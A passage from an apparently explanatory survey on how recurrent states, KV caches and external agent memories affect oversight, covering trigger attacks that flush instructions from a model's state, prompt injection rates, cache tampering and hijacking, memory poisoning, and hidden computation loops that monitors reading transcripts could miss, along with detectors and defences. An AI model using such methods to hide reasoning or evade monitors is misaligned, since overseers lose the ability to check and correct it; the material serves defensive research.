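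Mamba's accuracy fell even without a request to forget. An imitation of a finished answer lowered accuracy by 7.5 points when it announced the deletion of the earlier text, and by 5.4 points when the researchers reworded it to say the text would be kept. Reminding the model to concentrate on the first abstract helped somewhat, raising its average score with a trigger from 0.09 to 0.17.

Jamba, a hybrid with 52 billion parameters, was practically immune to these triggers. According to the paper's abstract, Jamba collapses under some others, and one trigger from an automated search did reduce its score to zero. However, that trigger contained a special marker that normally signals the end of a text, and it also reduced the score of Pythia, a transformer, to zero. Because Pythia collapsed too, Le Mercier and colleagues don't attribute the result to recurrence alone, although instruction-tuned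 transformers resisted the trigger.

Their main evidence against Jamba comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text the model is supposed to process. They measured how often the hidden instruction succeeded on three simple tasks, such as detecting spam, and whether text placed before the instruction changed that rate.

| Text before the hidden instruction | Jamba | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
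|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Imitation of a finished answer | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| Several distractions combined | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |

The combined distractions helped the attack much more on Jamba than on either transformer, and Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that damage to the recurrent state makes hybrids easier to hijack. The middle row weakens that conclusion, because imitating a finished answer made the attack about 1.46 times as successful on both Jamba and Llama 70B, and Llama has no recurrent state. Nobody measured whether Jamba had forgotten anything during these attacks, and the models differ in how their developers trained them to resist injections.

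The newer Mamba-2 was more robust to the seven triggers, but a targeted search found others that reduced its score to zero. The score of Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, a hybrid based on Mamba-2, fell from 0.892 to 0.683 with one of the seven triggers and rose slightly with the other six. The same mathematical argument should apply to Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, because they also let each token determine how much of the state to keep, but the experiments covered only designs based on Mamba.

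This attack is most worrying for oversight because it makes the model's memory differ from the transcript. Suppose the engineers tell the debugging agent to stay away from the live payment system, and a file it reads later flushes that instruction out of its state. The instruction is still in the transcript, so a monitor would assume that the agent is taking it into account. A filter that looks for hidden commands might also miss the trigger, because the trigger needn't contain a command. The danger to agents is plausible but hasn't been demonstrated so far, since the tests measured only short answers about abstracts.

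### Screening text for triggers

The triggers leave signs inside the model. In Mamba-2.8b, the strength of one middle layer's output just after the trigger had a correlation of −0.97 with the test score, so the stronger the output, the more the model had forgotten. *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) describes a detector based on these signs. Before another model reads a document, the detector runs it through a separate Mamba model, calculates 409 statistics for each token and uses a conventional classifier to flag suspicious tokens.

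The researchers tested CLASP on 2,483 résumés, each in a clean version, a version with triggers and a version with harmless phrases of similar form. Its F1 score, which combines the share of triggers it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 99.3 percent for whole documents. The score fell to 91.6 percent when the triggers had a different structure from those in its training data. A third of the test documents contained triggers. Most companies would encounter far fewer, so false alarms would make up a larger share of their alarms.

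CLASP processes about 1,000 tokens per second, which is fast enough for résumés, but a million tokens would take about 16 minutes. It has to catch a trigger before the state loses its contents, because it can't restore them afterward. An attacker who knows how CLASP works could also search for triggers that don't produce the usual signs.

### A cache entry is easy to find but hard to remove

A transformer's KV cache should be easier to correct than a recurrent state, because it has separate entries for every token. People can also recover the input text from a cache. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes an attack that did this perfectly for LLaMA-7B, given some prior knowledge. An overseer could use the attack to check a cache, but a thief could use it to read someone else's conversation. It recovers only the input text, so it wouldn't show an overseer how the model interpreted that text.

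That difference is crucial for editing. Li gave models an order's status and a rule, for example that they may cancel an order only if its status is "pending". Li then changed the status to "shipped" and recalculated the cache entries for that word alone. The models still acted as if the order were pending. While reading the prompt, they had already computed the decision and stored it in the entries of later tokens, often punctuation marks or line breaks. The status word's own entries accounted for less than 1 percent of the decision. The same thing happened in four families of transformers.

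Both recalculating every entry after the changed word and adding a short correction at the end of the prompt fixed the decision. Changing the word alone worked only if the model then wrote out its reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model then fully switched to the new decision, because it went back to the status instead of relying on its stored conclusion. Written reasoning therefore made the model's memory easier to correct as well as to read.

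Deleting text from a cache causes the same difficulty. Later entries still reflect the deleted passage, and asking the model to ignore it is unreliable. In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that replaces the deleted passage's entries with new ones meant to cancel its influence. In a simple number-recall test, this worked almost as well as recalculating everything after the deletion. The add-on did less well when the passage was a misleading fact in a long document or a malicious instruction about which tool to use. Recalculating took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long as using the add-on in the document tests and 10.7 times as long in the tool test. Someone also has to identify the bad passage first, and the researchers tested removing only one passage at a time.

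Edits can have side effects here too. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) reports that hiding the entries for an outdated quantity shifted all eight models tested towards the new value, but made six of them worse at giving complete answers. Recalculating the later entries may also remove a connection that the model needs to answer questions about the past. *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026) seeks a compromise by recalculating only as many entries as the user's compute budget allows.

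The only exact way to remove something from a cache is to go back to the point before it and reprocess the text after it. This also works for a recurrent state if the server has saved a copy from before that point, as the software for Kimi K3 does at intervals. The cache's separate entries are therefore less of an advantage for exact corrections than they seem. They matter more when nobody has noticed a problem, because a transformer can still look up an earlier instruction after a distracting passage.

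### Tampering with a stored cache

Altering a cache directly can severely impair a model. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, changed the stored keys of older models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 while they were running. On a test of finding answers in a text, the F1 score fell from 77.4 to 7.2. The researchers also tested three simple defences, but only against corruption too mild to reduce accuracy even without a defence. *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (2025) finds that swapping blocks of the cache in Qwen 3 models can steer a conversation to a topic the attacker chooses.

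These attacks assume that the attacker can already write to the cache. A hardware fault might provide that access. The Rowhammer technique reads some rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, simulated single bit flips in cache blocks that many users share because their requests begin with the same text. At 13 of the 16 bit positions in each number, a flip almost never produced gibberish, but it could change the answer. In one case, "Hydrogen" or "Helium" became "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen". The damage lasted as long as the block stayed in memory. No one has yet shown that an attacker can use Rowhammer to flip bits in a chosen block.

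*BlockJack* (2026) targets the table that records which cache blocks belong to which request. A fault there can make the model answer one user using another user's conversation, even though the cached vectors are intact.

Shared caches can cause trouble even when they work as designed. Some servers reuse the entries for a passage whenever the same words appear, regardless of what came before them. But those entries also reflect the earlier context, as the experiment with the order status showed. In *HijackKV*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploit this by submitting text that ends in a common, harmless passage. When another user's request contains the same passage, the server supplies the contaminated entries, which push the answer toward the attacker's goal even though the request contains none of the attacker's earlier text. As with a poisoned recurrent state, a monitor reading the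 transcript would see nothing wrong.

Mistakes in shared caches can do similar harm. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* that some systems confuse the caches of differently fine-tuned versions of a model, which lowered accuracy from 0.94 to 0.64. They fix this by including the exact model version and the group of permitted users in the label under which the server stores each entry.

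Yamamoto and Matsuura detect corruption with a checksum, a short number that changes if the data does, which they compare each time the server schedules a block for use. This catches any single flipped bit and barely slows the server. *KVGuard* (2026) checks whether the software is reading and writing the right cache entries, and also covers the code for some recurrent layers. For agents that pass caches to one another instead of text, *KVMARK* (2026) adds a hidden signal based on a secret key. Altering the cache enough to affect the next agent's reasoning should destroy the signal.

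All these checks look for changes that the model's normal operation wouldn't make. They suit a KV cache, whose finished entries should never change, but a checksum on a recurrent state can protect only a stored copy until it is used. It also wouldn't detect poisoning, because the model correctly calculates a poisoned state from the text it reads.

### Limiting what one write can do

If a single update can replace an outdated value in a recurrent state, text from an attacker can cause the same kind of update. In the Lightning Attention layers of MiniMax's earlier model, the state fades at a fixed rate, so an attacker's text couldn't make it fade faster, although it might still outweigh old content by adding a lot of new content. But these layers also can't replace an old value with a new one.

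The delta rule is a partial compromise because it can correct the value under one key and leave most others nearly unchanged. Gated versions protect the other values less, since they can also shrink the whole table at once.

A company could try to let untrusted text change the state less than trusted text can. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* already changes how strongly selected passages affect the state, and similar controls could limit how much a web page or an unfamiliar file can erase. If each untrusted token had to leave at least 99.9 percent of the state intact, a six-token trigger could remove at most 0.6 percent of it. A 1,000-token document could still remove 63 percent, so the limit would have to be stricter for long documents. The model would also be slower to drop an outdated belief when an untrusted document was right.

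## Memory stored outside the network

An agent can also keep what it learns in a store outside the network. Most current agents store text there, while some research systems store vectors. In test-time training, the model's own weights change as it reads. Those weights are part of the network, but the software has to keep each user's changed weights separate from the trained model, so overseers could save and restore them like any other store.

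### Notes, summaries and skills

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways text gets into an agent's long-term memory. Someone may tell the agent to remember something, or it may have standing instructions to save whatever seems relevant. The software may have the model summarise its work when the context window fills up or a session ends. Some agents also turn a finished task into a "skill", a set of steps to follow on similar tasks. In all but the first case, the model decides what to store. The agent debugging the web shop might, without being asked, save a skill for payment bugs that starts with checking the retry loop.

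Assistants also differ in how they read their memories. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) reports that ChatGPT puts every stored memory into the context, while the memory system Mem0 retrieves only the entries most similar to the user's request. With Mem0, overseers need a log of the retrieved entries, because the stored entries alone don't show what the model saw. Even with a log, they can't be sure the model used those entries. In an example from *Know It, Act on It* (2026), an agent remembers the user's pollen allergy but ignores it when planning a spring outing.

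Keeping better records can make text memories more useful as well as easier to oversee. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a system that stores a verifier's judgement with each memory and uses it to decide which memories to retrieve, merge or retire. The system beat the strongest rival memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The gain was 5.3 to 7.9 points on one set of web tasks and 2.4 to 3.5 points on terminal and programming tasks. For records like these, the alignment tax (the performance lost by making a system safer) may be negative.

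### Vectors at known addresses

The Neural Turing Machine, which Alex Graves and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2014, gave a neural network a separate memory with addresses. The memory is a table of slots, each holding a vector. The network gives every slot a weight, and the weights add up to 1. To read, it adds up the slots' contents in proportion to their weights. To write, it partly erases each slot and then adds new content:

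new slot = old slot ⊙ (1 − weight × erase) + weight × new content

The network sets the values of "erase", from 0 (keep) to 1 (clear). If "erase" is 1 and the weights are 0.9 on slot 7 and 0.1 on slot 8, slot 7 keeps 10 percent of its contents and slot 8 loses 10 percent. An item can also be spread over several slots, so having addresses doesn't guarantee that an item can be deleted completely without affecting others.

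Das, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Larimar*, designed a vector memory for editing and forgetting. One network turns each fact into a vector, a table of 512 slots stores the vectors, and a language model answers with the help of what it retrieves. A single calculation writes or removes a fact, without any training:

C′ = C + αWᵀW

M′ = M + αC′⁻¹Wᵀ(Z − WM)

M is the table, Z is the fact's vector, W is its address, and C records how the addresses in use overlap. Setting α to 1 writes the fact, and −1 removes it.

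Suppose a table has one slot, which holds the number 4, so C is 1. Writing 10 to the same slot raises C to 2 and changes M to 4 + (10 − 4)/2 = 7, the average of the two numbers. Removing the 10 returns C to 1 and M to 7 − (10 − 7) = 4, their original values. The erasing step described earlier for a recurrent state can't undo a write this exactly, because it also changes what overlapping keys return. But overseers have to know precisely what Larimar wrote, so they would need to keep the original text or its vector. Removing a 9 instead of the 10, for example, would leave the slot at 5.

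The researchers compared Larimar with ROME, which edits a model's weights, on 2,000 invented changes to facts. The 6-billion-parameter version of Larimar gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99.6 percent of cases, compared with 99.9 percent for ROME. When the question was reworded, Larimar's figure fell to 88.4 percent and ROME's to 99.1. Larimar was much faster, taking 1.7 seconds in a timing test over ten edits, compared with 13.9 for ROME.

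To test forgetting, Das and colleagues stored 512 facts in Larimar's memory, then replaced one with "unknown". Larimar no longer recalled that fact but still recalled 99.3 percent of the others. With 1,024 facts, twice the number of memory slots, it recalled only 71 percent of the others. Overfilling explains much of this loss, since accuracy had already dropped to 82 percent in a test with the same number of facts and no deletions. Blocking a fact that the language model itself had learned was harder. Rephrased questions still drew out the answer in 17.6 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for ROME.

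Larimar also lost little recall as inputs grew longer. When the number of news facts in a text rose from 64 to 256, its recall fell from 82 to 80 percent, while that of Mistral 7B, an ordinary language model, fell from 98 to 42 percent. However, *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?* (2025), which builds on Larimar, finds Larimar's mechanisms insufficient for questions that require connecting several facts.

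A newer system, Memorilla (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026), handles such questions better. It stores one vector for each passage of text. For each question, a trained module draws on the whole store and passes 16 vectors to an unmodified language model. Memorilla's accuracy in checking claims stayed between 80 and 89 percent as the number of facts combined in each claim rose from one to four, while the accuracy of a system that retrieved 50 passages as text fell from 79 to 52 percent. Across eight benchmarks, Memorilla averaged 49.7 and Mem0, which stores memories as text, averaged 38.0. This comparison favours Memorilla because Fallahpour and colleagues trained its module on examples from the same benchmarks, and Mem0 had no such training. Retrieved text worked better for "who" and "which" questions, where the exact name matters.

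Memorilla's store is fairly easy to manage because each vector comes from a known passage, so an overseer can delete the two together. The 16 vectors that reach the language model are harder to check, because they blend information from the whole store. *NextMem* (2026) proposes vectors that a decoder can turn back into the original text, which would help when nobody has kept that text. But the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists it as an advantage that such memories don't expose their contents as plain text. This may protect users' privacy, but it also makes the memories harder to oversee.

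### Weights that change as the model reads

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, let a model continue training on whatever it is reading. The model predicts each token of the text, and about every 1,000 tokens it adjusts some of its weights to reduce its errors:

new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient

The gradient shows how changing each weight would affect the error. The model can directly access only about the last 8,000 tokens, and it retains older text only through its effect on the weights. The updates change only the last quarter of the layers, where some weights stay fixed to protect what the model learned before. When the model writes a long text, it also trains on its own output.

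Google's Titans uses a related method inside individual layers, where a small network learns to return the right value for each key. Tandon and colleagues note that if this small network is just a table of numbers, training it gives the delta rule. Designs like Titans are therefore closely related to the recurrent layers in hybrid models.

On texts of 128,000 tokens, Tandon and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model read 2.7 times as fast as a transformer with full attention and predicted the text slightly better. But it was much worse at recalling details, finding a passkey hidden in a text of that length only 6 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for full attention. Training was also 3.4 times slower on texts of 8,000 tokens, and companies usually do most of their training on short texts.

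### What overseers could log and undo

| | Text | Vectors at addresses | Changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Each entry, with its source and time | Each vector, ideally with the text it came from | A copy of the weights after each update |
| Read | Directly | Through a trained decoder | No direct way to look up an item |
| Correct one item | Replace the entry and any notes based on it | Delete the vector, or subtract it exactly | No built-in operation |
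| Roll back | Restore an earlier version | Restore an earlier table | Restore a copy and reprocess the later text |

Logging changing weights takes a lot of storage. One of Tandon and colleagues' smaller models, with 760 million parameters, updates 88 million weights as it reads. At two bytes per weight, each copy of these weights takes up 176 MB. A text of 131,072 tokens causes 128 updates, so a full log would need about 22.5 GB, compared with about half a megabyte for the text itself.

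### Slow loops and fast loops

Text memories leave opaque serial depth unchanged, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that unreadable memories remove any fixed limit on it if they persist between sessions. Each session can load a saved vector, work on it and save the result for the next, so the unreadable computation can continue indefinitely.

The length of an unreadable chain depends largely on what the model is allowed to save, though. Memorilla's vectors all come from text. In one experiment, an agent playing a text adventure saved each turn this way and succeeded 24.2 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent when it had the full history in context. An unreadable chain could run from a saved turn through the vectors to the agent's next words, where it would end. *The Latent Space* (2026), another survey, also covers memories that a model makes directly from its own reasoning states,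 which could extend such a chain. A company that wanted vector memories could therefore limit the length of these chains by requiring the model to write everything it saves as text first.

Test-time training raises the same concern because each update can carry information from the top of the network back down. The error at the last layer determines how the weights in lower layers change, and those weights affect how the model processes the next batch. Redwood Research argues that a network could in principle use this to pass on everything in its top layer, and that it is hard to rule out in advance a particular model learning to do something similar. In Tandon and colleagues' design, updates can carry information back only to the start of the last quarter of the layers. But with 64 layers and 128 updates, that would still allow a chain through 128 × 16 = 2,048 layers, not counting the gradient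 calculations.

Redwood is less worried about a model that only continues ordinary training as it reads. Tandon and colleagues also choose the model's starting weights by how well it performs after these updates. This directly rewards the model for storing information in its weights that will be useful later, whether or not anyone can read it.

Redwood still considers both test-time training and persistent vector memories less worrying than Coconut, which feeds a vector back in at every step. It suggests that companies could use a looser measure of depth that ignores unreadable loops that take only one step per day or week. A daily loop takes 365 steps in a year, and overseers can test the agent between steps. Coconut could take that many steps in the time an ordinary model needs to write 365 tokens, which is less than a page. Test-time training falls in between, since a model that writes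 100 tokens per second would update its weights about every ten seconds.

Slow loops pose a distinct danger because they can carry a hidden intention from one session to the next. Redwood includes them in its main measure and finds it alarming that a company might train a model to keep storing and retrieving information people can't understand.

### Planted memories

Text memories avoid this problem, but they are easy to falsify. In a memory poisoning attack, someone plants text in a web page, email or file so that an agent reading it saves a false memory and acts on it later. The attacker doesn't need access to the memory and only has to succeed once.

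Dash and colleagues tried such attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and succeeded about half the time on average. Agents that saved and retrieved memories more readily were easier to attack.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models on 700 pairs of documents and false memories. When the models managed their own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64 percent of the false preferences and beliefs, and the other models saved 89 to 99.8 percent. Sonnet saved 6.5 percent of the false memories meant to change what an agent does, and the others saved 67 to 97 percent. Once such a memory came up in a related task, the agents acted on it in 60 to 89 percent of cases, with Sonnet at the low end.

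In unrelated tasks, the system retrieved these memories only 13 to 18 percent of the time, so a routine test could easily miss them. Good performance on ordinary work also doesn't show that an agent can resist poisoned memories. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten agents got 91 to 97 percent of tasks right with clean memories, but poisoned memories shifted their answers towards the attacker's goal 55 to 67 percent of the time.

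The success rates of these attacks depend heavily on the set-up. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that an earlier study, which reported that over 95 percent of injections succeeded, mostly used idealised conditions. Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 attacks on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They picked attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments, so the result shows that real products are vulnerable but not how often an attack would work.

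### Knowing where a memory came from

Many defences keep a record of each memory's source. A cryptographic signature can show who wrote an entry and whether anyone has changed it since. But if an agent reads a false claim and summarises it in its own words, the signature on the summary will still be valid, because the agent wrote it. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore also records which earlier entries influenced each new one, and how strongly. If strong links lead back to an outside source, the agent can still recall the entry, but the software blocks sensitive actions based on it, such as payments. In six banking tasks with a deliberately vulnerable set-up, attacks always succeeded against signatures alone and never against the full system.

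This works only if the software recognises the influence. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the measured strength of a link starts at 0.9 and falls by 30 percent with each further summary, so the fifth link has a strength of about 0.22. Software that ignored links below 0.3 would detect the influence after one summary, but it would miss the fifth link and trust that summary.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured the drawbacks of such a defence. Six models worked as office assistants for 60 simulated sessions, with and without planted memories. In one condition the models could see labels marking which memories came from outside documents, and in another the software also enforced the labels.

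| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Requests done correctly without asking the user, no attack: no defence | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
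| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 86% |

Showing the models the labels was nearly enough to protect four of them. Enforcement protected the other two much better, but it made all six involve the user more often. For example, when a real supplier emailed a new bank account number, the user had to confirm it once. The few attacks that still succeeded on Llama all did so because the simulated user wrongly approved a confirmation request. This user approved one in ten bad requests. When Motwani raised that rate to one in two, 15 percent of the attacks on Llama succeeded.

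Sloppy record-keeping caused some models more problems than enforcement did. When the labels were shown but not enforced, the software merged notes on the same topic and gave the result the lowest trust level among them. Details from the user could then become "untrusted" and expire, so the models asked for them again. Gemini completed only 70 percent of requests without asking. Motwani also found that removing everything a malicious document had influenced worked only if the agent's notes had preserved the record of sources.

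These attacks were simple and didn't adapt to the defence. Attacks that do adapt can succeed far more often. Pulipaka and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6 optimised instructions not to save memories from outside content, which reduced the success rate of injecting false preferences and beliefs to 6.2 percent. When they redesigned the attack to get around those instructions, the rate rose to 64.6 percent.

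Another defence, A-MemGuard, checks whether memories agree with one another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops over 95 percent of attacks and slows the system by about 15 percent. But according to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), the defence fails if an attacker floods the memory with forged entries that support each other, because the forgeries become the majority.

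Access rules can limit the damage from a bad entry. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes memories labeled with their source, version and sensitivity, so that a company can restrict who reads them and restore earlier versions. Such rules matter most when agents share a memory, because moving a private note into the shared store may give another agent information collected for a different task.

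These records help only if someone acts on them. Dash and colleagues find that agents typically save a memory without any check after the model decides to store it. Reviewing one session at a time may not be enough, because a false memory looks like a normal note when the agent saves it and a normal lookup when the agent uses it. In the earlier example, a planted comment leads the debugging agent to note that the payment tests already pass. An overseer reading a later session's transcript would have to trace that note back to the session in which the agent saved it, and from there to the comment.

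## Models designed to be easier to read

Companies adopted most of the designs described so far to save computation or to handle longer texts, and any effect on oversight was a by-product. A few research groups have instead changed the architecture to make a model easier to understand, then measured what they lost. Some try to move more of the reasoning into text, and others to make the numbers inside the network readable.

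### Letting a model stop at an early layer

A transformer normally runs every token through all its layers, even when the next token is obvious, as in the middle of "walkie-talkie". Training also rewards the model for predicting later tokens well, so it may use the spare layers to prepare something it will need several words later. None of that work has to appear in the text.

*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, by Karthik, Liza and Mariia, proposes training a model to use its full depth only for tokens that need it, and fewer layers for the rest. The three, whose mentors work at the AI safety group Geodesic Research, first considered a small model that reasons for longer, the swap OpenAI tested. They expected it to need far more computation to reach the same ability, because reinforcement learning scales worse than pretraining. Some work, such as recalling a fact,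 also takes less computation inside the network than in text.

After every fifth layer, the team adds a small "exit head" that calculates the probability of stopping there. If the model stops processing a token at layer 20 of 28, the token's vector is frozen and goes straight to the output. The remaining layers still calculate and store keys and values from the frozen vector, so later tokens can attend to this one as usual.

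In the first stage of training, the model learns where it could stop without changing what it writes. The team turns each layer's vector into a prediction of the next token and measures its divergence from the final prediction, which is zero if the two are identical. The target is:

probability of stopping = 2 × (1 − σ(F × divergence))

σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, so a layer that agrees with the final one gets a probability of 1. A larger F makes the rule stricter. At a divergence of 1, the probability is 88 percent if F is 0.25, 54 percent if F is 1, and 4 percent if F is 4.

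The team tried five values of F on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, using 50 grade-school maths problems. GPT-5 rated how coherent the written reasoning was.

| F | Tokens that stopped early | Layers saved on average | Coherence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0% | 0% | 8.9 |
| 4 | 37% | 4.6% | 8.5 |
| 2 | 43% | 5.3% | 8.4 |
| 1 | 47% | 6.4% | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 8.1% | 5.5 |
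| 0.25 | 59% | 22.4% | 1.1 |

The team chose an F of 1. Nearly half the tokens then stopped early, but mostly between layers 20 and 25, so tokens skipped fewer than two of the 28 layers on average.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning to make the model stop earlier still. The same team reports the results in a later paper (Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues, *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning*, 2026). The reward is:

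reward = task score − λ × average stopping layer − β × drift from the original model

A company could raise λ where oversight matters more than performance and lower it elsewhere. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on questions about what characters in a story know or believe. Over 380 steps, accuracy rose from 47 percent to between 55 and 60 percent, while the average share of layers used fell from 98 percent to about 95 percent, and to 90 percent in some runs. For the most part, the model learned only to skip the last layer.

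Early stopping may still reduce accuracy, even though accuracy rose after training. The training also rewarded correct answers, which would normally raise accuracy by itself, and the team compared the trained model only with the model before reinforcement learning. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained the same way but with λ set to zero.

It is also unclear whether any reasoning moved into the text. Pavlova and colleagues don't discuss whether the chains of thought got longer, and they leave tests of monitorability for later. A model that uses 5 percent fewer layers has nearly as much room for unwritten reasoning as before. Its opaque serial depth doesn't fall at all, because it can still run any token through every layer.

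If much stronger training worked, it would help with long tasks, since it affects every token an agent writes. A log of the layer at which the model stops for each token might also be useful, because an agent that used all its layers on very predictable words might be working on something else. Nobody has tested this as a warning sign.

Karthik and colleagues hope for a negative alignment tax, because skipping layers saves computation. But if each token uses 95 percent of the layers, a chain of thought only about 5 percent longer would cancel the saving, and the method is meant to produce longer chains of thought.

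### Checking that the words matter

A model under pressure to stop early might write filler to gain computing time, then justify a decision it had already made in its first few layers. Karthik and colleagues propose testing for this by replacing tokens in the chain of thought. If the agent fixing the double-charging bug has written "The retry loop sends the request twice," testers could change "retry loop" to "payment function" and let the agent continue. If it still edits the retry loop, it may not have been relying on that sentence.

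The paraphrase test described earlier might change the sentence to "After a timeout, the request goes out again". It is meant to detect a private code rather than filler. A model trained to stop early would need tests for both.

Both tests are harder to interpret on a long task, because the agent may work out the correct conclusion again from source code it has already read. Testers also have to recalculate the KV cache from the changed words onward, as in the experiment with the order status. The early-exit project hasn't reported results from either test.

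### Weight-sparse transformers

Other groups leave the written reasoning alone and try to simplify the network. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the connections in an ordinary model as a dense web that no human can easily decipher. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the others to zero, gradually tightening this limit until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models.

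The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the probability of the right answer at roughly 86 percent. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction error. Disabling only these circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks, so the models depend on them.

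The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections, few enough for a person to follow the whole circuit. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head finds the opening mark by its key and copies the value, which the model uses to choose the matching closing mark. A KV cache stores these keys and values, so people know which number in the model's working memory records the type of mark, and changing that number should change the closing mark.

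Gao and colleagues also understood a circuit for nested lists well enough to predict its mistakes. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text. They predicted that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that findings from a sparse model can apply to other models.

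Explaining each of three circuits took a researcher about a day. Even the bracket circuit wasn't fully isolated. Its main parts had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation left out minor parts with another 1,217.

### The price of sparse weights

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Better training methods could reduce the difference, since the current one leaves many neurons unused. But Gao and colleagues doubt that weight-sparse models will ever approach the efficiency of ordinary ones or reach the capabilities of leading models.

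OpenAI's researchers also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both the computing these models need and this limit on size as drawbacks. However, within the range OpenAI tested, enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made it both more capable and easier to read.

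In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether people could understand a weight-sparse transformer one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the transformer's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program to identify those places. They accepted the program as an explanation only if it reliably predicted the weight's effect on new text.

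| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable explanation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model with the same architecture, trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparse weights are much easier to explain, but most of them still have no reliable short explanation. Drori's sparse story model combines a sparse core with an ordinary output layer. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, this design loses less capability than making the whole model sparse.

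A company might also get some of the benefit without replacing its main model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them before every attention and feed-forward step. The two models match closely enough that a mixture of their layers still predicts text well. In one test, the researchers changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used the bridges to apply the change to a four-layer ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make the ordinary model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect.

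For long tasks, Gao and colleagues' most relevant suggestion is to train a bridged sparse model only on a narrow area such as deception. An overseer could then check an agent's activations for the relevant signals at every step. So far, the circuits explain only single-token choices. The researchers expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large and don't rule out that some behaviour has no simple description.

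### Limiting the number of active neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) restrict how many neurons can be active, without restricting the weights. They trained their main model, which has five layers, on short children's stories. For each token, only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's feed-forward part pass on a result.

To test how readable the neurons are, the researchers had a language model describe what activates a neuron, then use the description to pick out new texts that activate it. The language model was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for neurons from an ordinary model with the same prediction error and 50 percent for guessing. The circuits behind individual predictions were also small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to predict "eat" nearly as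 confidently as the full model did. One of them represented a character's hunger, and forcing it to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely. In 15 further examples, the median circuit had 12 neurons.

The ordinary model needed only 1,024 neurons per layer to reach the same error, an eighth as many. Korznikov and colleagues report a much smaller increase in width, 2.3 times, but that figure is for going from 64 active neurons to eight, not for switching from an ordinary model. They note that mixture-of-experts models already add width without a proportional increase in computation. However, extra width can go unused; with 16,384 neurons per layer and eight active, 23 percent were almost never active.

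An overseer could log 40 active neurons for every token, even during a long task. But the design doesn't restrict the keys and values in the KV cache, so the log would show what the model is processing at each token without making its stored memory readable.

### Steerling-8B's built-in concepts

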